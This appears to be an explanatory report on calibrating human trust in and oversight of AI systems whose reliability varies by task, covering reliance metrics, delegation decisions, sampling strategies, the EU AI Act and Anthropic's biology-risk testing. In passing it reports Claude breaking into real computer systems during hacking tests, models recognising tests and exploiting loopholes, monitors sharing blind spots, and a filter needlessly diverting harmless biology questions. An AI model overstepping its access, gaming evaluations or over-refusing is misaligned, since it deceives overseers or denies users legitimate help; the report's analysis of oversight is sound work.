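miscalibration = Σ w · |b − r|

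For each kind of task, w is its share of all tasks, b is how reliable the user believes the AI is, and r is how reliable it actually is. Here the result is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25.

The number of task categories is a practical choice. With a single category, the formula only compares averages, and with thousands, nobody could collect enough results for each. Separating tasks is useful when the user can tell them apart beforehand and the AI's reliability on them differs enough to change what the user should do.

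### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Calibration concerns beliefs. To find out whether people use a system too much or too little, researchers count what they do with its answers:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

underreliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

By these measures, overreliance in Shaw and Nave's first experiment with puzzles was 80% and underreliance 7%.

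Both the overreliance rate and the underreliance rate are necessary. Suppose two people each accept 70 of 100 answers from a system that is right 70 times. The first accepts exactly the right ones. The second accepts answers at random, and so accepts about 21 of the 30 wrong answers (70% overreliance) and rejects about 21 of the 70 right ones (30% underreliance). Both people's acceptance rates match the system's accuracy. Yet Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that researchers have used how often people agree with an AI system as a measure of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

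Some people who accept a system's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, so a stricter method asks people for their own answer before they see the system's. Overreliance is then the share of cases in which someone who was right switches to the system's wrong answer, and underreliance is the share in which someone who was wrong keeps their answer even though the system was right.

These counts also leave out cases where a system gives no answer, such as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the software didn't flag. Automation researchers call this an omission error, and following a wrong recommendation a commission error.

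### Why users meet the gaps so often

A good average score can leave users unprepared for how often a system fails them. The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers one explanation, which he introduces with a bridge. The pylons are things the system knows, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans. Averaged over the walk, the span underfoot is

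0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A walker who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would wrongly conclude from the simple average that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A random point is more likely to fall in a large gap than in a small one because large gaps take up more room.

The full model places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the correct answers at points scattered randomly along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For a task between two known points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between them. Gans assumes that the true answer wanders at random from one task to the next, like a particle jostled in water. If a task lies at distance a from one known point and distance b from the other, the expected squared error is then

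σ² = a·b / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. Two tasks that look alike can therefore have very different errors if one lies in a wide gap between known points.

The average gap has length 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The average squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would suggest. Using the system on a task is worth 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is the squared error at which the user would do just as well without the system. A user who can't see the gaps has to make one decision for all tasks, and should use the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

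A user who can see the gaps does better by using the system only where σ² is below q. At the threshold, using the system for everything brings no net benefit. Gans's formulas imply that a user with perfect knowledge of the gaps would then use it on about 61% of tasks and gain, averaged over all tasks, about a third of the value of perfect answers. If the known points were four times as dense, using the system for everything would bring 75% of the value of perfect answers, and knowing the gaps would add only 0.2 percentage points. Knowing where a system fails is most valuable when the system is useful for some tasks but too unreliable to trust on all of them.

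The inspection paradox depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. Developers probably focus on what people ask about most, which would put the known points where the users are. If people on the bridge spent 80% of their time on the short spans, the average span beneath them would be 3.2 metres, and the simple average would make the bridge look worse than it is. The paradox therefore applies best to people with unusual tasks.

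Gans also concludes that adding more known points shrinks every gap but leaves the system just as uneven in relative terms. This result follows from the assumption that the points are scattered at random. A developer who deliberately fills the widest gaps can do better. In the model, spacing the same number of points evenly would halve the average error.

### Delegating with one success rate or two

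OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research, gives rough estimates of how agents' success rates differ between tasks, which an average would hide. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October its agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

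Suppose a researcher has equal numbers of both tasks, gains 1 from each success and loses 2 from each failure. Handing over a task with success rate p is worth

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

so it pays only if p is above two-thirds. A researcher who knows only the average, 52%, expects to lose 0.44 per task and delegates nothing. One who knows both rates delegates the monitoring, gains 0.37 on each of those tasks, and keeps the serving code, where delegation would lose 1.25 per task.

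In this case, ignorance makes the researcher too cautious, but with lower stakes it makes the researcher not cautious enough. The table shows the average gain over all tasks for different losses.

| Loss from a failure | Knows only the average | Knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Delegates everything: 0.40 | Delegates everything: 0.40 |
| 1 | Delegates everything: 0.04 | Delegates monitoring: 0.29 |
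| 2 | Delegates nothing: 0 | Delegates monitoring: 0.19 |
| 4 | Delegates nothing: 0 | Delegates nothing: 0 |

Knowing both rates changes the decision when the loss from a failure is between about 0.33 and 3.76 times the gain from a success. Within that range, a researcher who knows only the average rate delegates too much if the ratio is below about 1.08 and too little if it is above. Outside the range, knowing both rates doesn't help, because the best policy is the same for both tasks.

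The real decision is more complicated because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The 25% success rate therefore covers only the serving code they thought worth trying, and the rate could be lower for the rest. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate affect its comparisons over time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as failing 75% of these tasks, but the 25% counts only successes without help, and some of the other tasks may have ended well after a person stepped in. The 79% is also an average, so agents may catch nearly every crashed run but miss most of the subtle problems. In that case, a researcher who delegates all monitoring would again be assuming that success at one task carries over to another.

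### Telling people about a system's limits

The obvious remedy is to tell users what a system does badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 British adults chosen to resemble the population. (XAI is explainable AI, which shows something of how it reaches a result.) Each participant judged 15 predictions from a system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Each photograph came with a melanoma score, a reliability score that showed how familiar the image was to the system, and a map of the pixels that had influenced the result. Participants rated their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100 and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

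Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw two examples each. The last group saw two examples and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same mole.

| What participants saw beforehand | Average trust in predictions |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
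| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus the warning about altered photographs | 73 |

People who had read the warning trusted the predictions most, about 6 points more than people who saw no examples. The gap barely shrank when the researchers adjusted for differences such as general willingness to trust AI. But the people who read the warning had also seen examples, so this gap can't be attributed to the warning alone. The groups in the last two rows differ only in the warning, and the 2-point gap between them could easily be chance. So the warning had no clear effect on trust in either direction. Perhaps people took the openness as a sign of honesty, or perhaps they didn't know what to do with the information. They learned that the system was fragile but not which predictions to doubt.

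Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limits partly improved calibration. They compared participants' trust with six measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases each person saw, and found a difference between the warned group and the group without examples on three of them. But these comparisons use each person's average over the 15 cases, so they have the same weakness as a single trust score. Someone who rated every prediction 70 could look well calibrated without noticing which predictions were doubtful.

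The study also shows that the idea of trust easily confuses people. Participants' ratings of how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93, so most people seem to have given nearly the same answer three times. The display could also be puzzling. In one case, it showed a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, which looks decisive, but a reliability score of 11, which means that the image was unlike the system's training data. Whether participants lowered their trust in such cases matters more for calibration, but Ventura and colleagues leave that question to later analysis.

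A general warning can also fail by lowering trust on every task. If the user who assumed 70% accuracy reads that AI makes mistakes and drops to 55% for every task, the error on the strong task grows from 25 to 40 points, while the error on the weak one shrinks from 25 to 10. The average error is still 25 points, as it would be for any single estimate between 45% and 95%. The warning may still be worthwhile if wrong answers do much more harm than right ones do good, but it reduces overtrust on weak tasks while increasing undertrust on strong ones. A warning that the system often miscounts objects in pictures is more useful, because users can recognise the tasks it applies to. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" description lowered people's general expectations and still left more of them with the best mixed policy, but those participants could also see the result of every choice.

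### Warnings and corrections during use

Advice given beforehand is easy to forget, so some researchers have tried to intervene at the moment someone trusts a system too much. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot with software that continually compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. If the two differ by more than a small threshold, the software shows a message, and the chatbot may also receive an instruction to correct or explain its answer.

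Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. An observer sometimes secretly had the chatbot give flawed answers. After 16 of 25 flawed answers, the estimate of the participant's trust didn't change.

The standing message for people who trusted the chatbot too much was a reminder to verify the output carefully because the system can make mistakes. On its own, it left the estimate of trust unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions. Many chatbots display a similar sentence under every conversation, and this small test gives no reason to expect it to have much effect.

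Corrections looked far more effective, narrowing the gap all six times the chatbot gave one to someone who trusted it too much. But the software counted each correction as evidence that the chatbot was trustworthy, so the gap narrowed because the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness rose. The participants' own trust also rose in three of the six cases. Explanations without corrections raised trust in three of four cases where it was already too high, and narrowed the gap in only one. Ding and colleagues designed the test to find faults in the software and don't claim that it shows cause and effect.

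One fault Ding and colleagues found was competence inference built into the software. It began every session by assuming that the chatbot was 92.5% trustworthy, which was the chatbot's score on the MMLU exam questions, and it classified anyone who started with less trust than that as trusting the chatbot too little. In one legal session, a participant with no legal background began at about 66%, which was sensible caution about a general chatbot doing legal work. The software classified this as undertrust, for which its standard message is that the system performs well in general and users can rely on it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting estimate should come from evidence about the task at hand.

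### Confidence displays, practice and profiles

A confidence display gives users an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, which a general warning does not. In principle this could help a great deal, since Steyvers and colleagues found that models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than users did. They also found that the gap narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence. However, a display helps only if the model's estimates are accurate, and showing high confidence makes matters worse when the model has miscounted.

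In their review of earlier research, Ventura and colleagues report that the accuracy people observe while using a system often influences their trust and reliance more than its stated accuracy or confidence. Early impressions can also shape how people use a system later. Another approach the review mentions is to make users commit to their own answer before they see the system's. This reduces overreliance and can make the person and the system more accurate together, but it takes extra effort on every task, including the many where the system is right.

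Practice should improve calibration if users find out whether each answer was right. In the skin-cancer study, Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants never learned which predictions were correct. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, although they were also paid for solving puzzles correctly.

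Even with perfect feedback, users need time to learn where an AI system is reliable. Gans derives a limit on how fast they can learn this, and shows that learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. OpenAI's two success rates, 25% on serving-code tasks and 79% on monitoring tasks, illustrate the difficulty. If a failure loses twice what a success gains, delegation breaks even at a 67% success rate. A researcher would need only four or five serving-code tasks to place the 25% rate two standard errors below break-even, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than chance. Placing the 79% rate as far above break-even would take about 44 monitoring tasks. The researcher can therefore detect a severe weakness much sooner than a moderate strength, but has to start again for each new kind of task and perhaps for each new model.

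Users could skip much of this if developers published results by task. Morris and colleagues propose such profiles alongside their jaggedness index and argue that the profiles would make models safer and easier to use. Gans suggests that evaluators report the worst results among groups of tasks as well as the average. The delegation example shows how much a profile could help someone who reads and acts on it, but neither Gans nor Morris and colleagues test whether people would do so. A profile with 50 rows might help a company decide where to use a model but not help someone who wants a quick answer. Users would also have to match their task to a row, and they could choose the wrong one if they misjudge which tasks are alike.

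### When there is no right answer

All of these measures depend on knowing which answers were right. Benk and Sokol think researchers apply the idea of calibrated trust far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to believe the tool, but that reveals little about whether the decision was good.

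In their view, calibration requires a known right answer, a fixed standard for judging answers, and a person who has already settled on their goals and options. These conditions hold for what decision theorists call small-world problems, such as which of two paths is shorter. In large-world problems, people don't know all the options or consequences, and may not yet know what they want. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear or asked a more experienced hiker, but a tool that only compares paths reduces the decision to left or right. An AI system can also change its user's goals during a conversation, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

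Benk and Sokol consider the reply that researchers just need a better formal theory. Guo and colleagues, for example, compare what people do with the best that a perfectly rational person could have done with the same information. Benk and Sokol answer that this approach works only once somebody has specified every outcome and its value, which is the difficult part.

Defenders of calibration can also reply that the hiker's mistake was to treat a tool that was reliable about distance as a guide to safety. A hiker who calibrated trust task by task would have believed the tool about which path was shorter and looked elsewhere for advice about the storm. One accident also doesn't show that the decision was bad. Somebody could count how often people who followed the tool got hurt over many hikes, and that would provide a separate record for safety. Many large decisions include questions that can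 be checked against a record in this way. A city choosing where to build a hospital can check an AI system's past forecasts of patient numbers, though no record can settle how much the needs of a remote village should count against those of a crowded suburb.

On this reply, calibration still applies to the parts of a decision that have right answers, and Benk and Sokol accept that it is useful there. But it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job and, during the conversation, changes their mind about what they want from work. Counting right and wrong answers afterward could not show whether that person relied on the chatbot too much. Benk and Sokol would judge such a decision by how the person reached it, including whether they considered the alternatives and chose in line with their goals. They admit that this is hard to accept in practice, since most people would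 find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, even if the reasoning was sound.

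## Oversight of systems with uneven abilities

Someone asking a chatbot for advice can weigh each answer as it comes, but a hospital or government agency that receives thousands of AI outputs a day has to decide in advance which ones its staff will check. Calibrated oversight means checking in proportion to how likely an error is on the specific task and how much harm it would do, regardless of the system's general reputation.

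Suppose an insurance company uses one AI system for three tasks, with 1,000 cases of each a week.

| Task | Cases with an error | Loss per error | Expected weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising letters | 1% | $20 | $200 |
| Assessing damage in photographs | 15% | $200 | $30,000 |
| Calculating payouts | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Staff have time for 1,000 checks a week and catch every error in the cases they check. Spreading the checks evenly prevents $13,400 of losses a week. Checking only the payouts, because they look like the hardest work, prevents $10,000, while checking only the photographs prevents $30,000. If a check costs $5, checking the summaries loses money, since each check saves 20 cents on average.

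The company can learn these error rates only by checking some cases of every kind. Checking a few summaries is worthwhile because the next version of the system may be worse at summarizing.

### Habits that work with people

A manager who has seen a new employee do difficult work well can usually stop checking the simple work. Staff who supervise an AI system in the same way will check less carefully on tasks they think are easy, but Dreyfuss and Raux's participants overestimated ChatGPT on such tasks. Papenmeier and colleagues found that errors on easy tasks are easy to spot, so requiring reviewers to look at some easy cases might be effective and take little effort.

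Organisations also treat a system's good record on one task as evidence that it will do well on another. An agency might use a system to draft letters for a year without complaints and then let it decide who qualifies for benefits. This can go badly because a system's abilities can differ widely between tasks. OpenAI's coding agents, for example, are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users. An organisation can protect itself by testing and approving a system separately for each task, and repeating the tests when the task or the model changes. This takes time, and a company that updates its models every two months may not finish one round of tests before the next is due.

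### How many outputs to check

Many organisations check a small random sample of outputs. This works for common errors but easily misses a narrow valley, meaning a small group of cases that the system handles very badly. If a type of failure affects 1% of cases, the chance that a random sample of n outputs includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If a problem appears in 1% of a system's outputs, someone must check at least 299 randomly chosen outputs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up) to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Someone who checks 50 has only a 39% chance.

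| Share of cases with the failure | Outputs to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer who notices only half of them needs 598 outputs instead of 299.

Targeting the tasks where a system is weak helps reviewers find failures far more than enlarging a random sample does. Suppose a system fails on 1% of its work, and all the failures involve handwritten forms, which make up 2% of the work. The system then fails on half of those forms, so checking five of them gives a 97% chance of finding a failure. Reviewers can start with known weaknesses, such as counting objects in pictures, but they still need random checks to find unknown ones.

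Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

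That is one incident per 120 million transcripts. A random sample of 141,000 would have had about a 0.1% chance of including any, so Anthropic found the first three only because it had a good idea where to look. No human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts, but a model that reviews another model's work also has uneven abilities, and the two may share blind spots.

### What European law asks of overseers

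The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge of it must be able to:

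- understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

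These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to let companies have technical standards and guidelines before they must comply.

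Article 14 comes close to calibrated oversight, but it ties the amount of oversight to a system's risks and context and does not mention differences between tasks. A recruitment system might be excellent at summarising applications but poor at reading scanned certificates. The duty to make a system's limits understandable could cover that difference if the provider knows about it and describes it task by task.

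The provider also may not know how its customers will use the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how the law unequally divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and the organisations that deploy their systems. The provider has to enable the overseer to be aware of the bias, but the deploying organisation sets the overseer's workload and deadlines.

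### Whether overseers can do this

Nobody can yet measure how well overseers perform under Article 14, but existing experiments give reasons to doubt that they perform well. Ventura and colleagues tried a warning, and Ding and colleagues tried reminders. Both results suggest that awareness alone achieves little.

In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, participants who received feedback and payment rejected about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers as the others did, though they still accepted most of the wrong ones. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an opinion piece on an online forum, therefore goes too far in arguing that there is no evidence that oversight works.

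The value of such an overseer depends on how reliable the system is at the task. Suppose an overseer rejects 20% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones, as participants did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| System's success rate on the task | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 35 |
| 90% | 20 | 63 |
| 99% | 2 | 69 |

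Most of this overseer's interventions are justified where the system is weak, but 69 out of 71 are mistakes where it is very strong. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and the overseer corrects every wrong answer they reject, they do more good than harm only when the system's success rate is below about 74%. Real overseers would probably adjust to the system's record, but the example shows why adding a person doesn't automatically make a process safer. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes one expert who complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea".

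A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If each reviewer independently misses 80% of errors, both will miss the same 64%, and they will miss more if the same plausible explanation persuades both.

Knowledge of the subject may help more than knowledge of automation bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, describes exercises in which people planned biological projects with the model. The model's plans were optimistic, and some contained figures that were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten. It readily revised the plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. In one exercise, teams with plant-disease specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. But the specialist teams scored only slightly higher overall than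 teams of general microbiologists, and one general team beat a specialist team on every measure. Because the exercise had only five teams, it is weak evidence about how much expertise an overseer needs.

### Testing dangerous abilities field by field

AI companies oversee their own models partly through safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these frameworks as sets of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model's ability in a field such as biology or hacking has crossed a threshold, the company applies safeguards it has specified in advance. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

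Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists plan attacks with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (no better than textbooks) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median rating was 2. The model's results on automated tests were uneven even within biology. It scored 0.58 on virology questions that included images, compared with an expert average of 0.22. On a test of designing DNA fragments, it met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1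 but not CB-2, because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Testing each field separately suits an uneven system. A company that does this doesn't have to assume that a model is harmless in biology because it makes simple counting mistakes, or dangerous there because it is good at hacking. It can also limit safeguards to the fields that need them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, and organisations can get access to Mythos if they apply and pass Anthropic's checks.

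However, separate tests can miss dangerous combinations. Morris and colleagues point out that the companies' frameworks are designed to detect spikes in particular fields, and recommend also tracking the general floor of ability. Suppose an attack needs three abilities from different fields, and a model's chance of success with each rises from 50% to 70%. If the threshold in each field is 80%, the model crosses none of them, but its chance of succeeding at all three rises from 12.5% to 34%.

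Tests also underestimate a model if the testers fail to bring out its full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. Safety training can make a model refuse dangerous tasks it could do, so Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on a version without that training. Even this version occasionally refused. Results depend on who uses the model, too. Two of the three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third rated it 0.

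In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but find the evidence thin. They note that the judgment may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no independent check of its biology results, although it had arranged one for other risks. They also estimate that human participants in an RNA sequence design test had two to ten times as many resources as the model. Giving the model more resources would show whether its score was limited by ability or by time.

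The way companies define thresholds can also favour the conclusion that a model is safe. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that nobody can ethically test whether a model could help build a real weapon from start to finish. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold would take evidence about nearly the whole process, but a company can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one missing ability. That conclusion may be correct for a model working alone, but it is less reassuring when a well-funded team using the model might supply the missing ability.

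### The November 2026 judgment on biology

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), from a newsletter on AI, quotes the main findings. Teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

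But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but calls such judgments "a function of vibes" and asks what higher score would have changed the answer. Each new model does a little better, and Anthropic decides afterwards whether the improvement matters. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that these tests will reveal such a sudden jump in ability in advance.

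The earlier example of a ten-step project supports this doubt, because only fixing the weak step made much difference. A model can therefore improve for months with little effect on the danger, then become much more dangerous when one weakness disappears. That could happen between tests. It could even happen without a new model, if users find a better way to work with the old one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model below CB-2 partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This argument is reasonable for each model but gives little assurance about the next one, since specific weaknesses can shrink quickly.

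Intermediate warning levels would address part of the problem. Under the proposal, companies would commit in advance to act on results they can measure, such as how much time a model saves or how often experts have to correct it. If Anthropic had set a warning level at ten working days saved, Mythos 5.2 would have triggered it, but Opus 5.5 would not have. Choosing the number would still take judgment, but the company would have to choose it before seeing the results. Warning levels for the weakest steps, such as a feasibility score of 5, would probably be more informative than another measure of speed.

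### The costs of too much and too little

Anthropic already restricts models it judges to be below CB-2, and these precautions also affect harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update to a filter that had been sending biology questions to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced these switches by about 85%, and Anthropic expected users to notice the difference mostly on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. If the new filter stops as many dangerous requests as the old one did, at least 85% of the earlier switches were unnecessary.

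A filter with that many false alarms can still be worthwhile when the possible harm is large enough. Suppose it blocks 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one, and each harmless question blocked costs a user $5 in lost time, for a total of $5,000. If the dangerous question has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion catastrophe, blocking it saves $100,000 on average. If the chance is one in 10 million, blocking it saves only $1,000 on average, less than the $5,000 cost. Current evidence, including the laboratory trial with novices, can't settle which probability is closer to the truth.

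Governments face the same uncertainty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, call it an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. They make no specific policy recommendations, but they warn that testing before release has become less reliable. Models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

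Bengio and colleagues group protective measures into four layers: changes to training, safeguards at deployment, monitoring after release, and preparations that help society withstand harm. If a test before release misses a sudden improvement in a model's biology skills, monitoring may still catch someone trying to exploit it. Extra layers add less protection when they share a weakness, for example when the monitoring model misreads the same pictures as the model it monitors.

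The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily people can undo them. Anthropic could loosen its filter once it saw how many harmless questions it caught, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon after they have spread. This difference favours caution where one error could be catastrophic, but it is a poor reason to check every letter an insurance company's system summarises, especially if that leaves nobody to look at the photographs.
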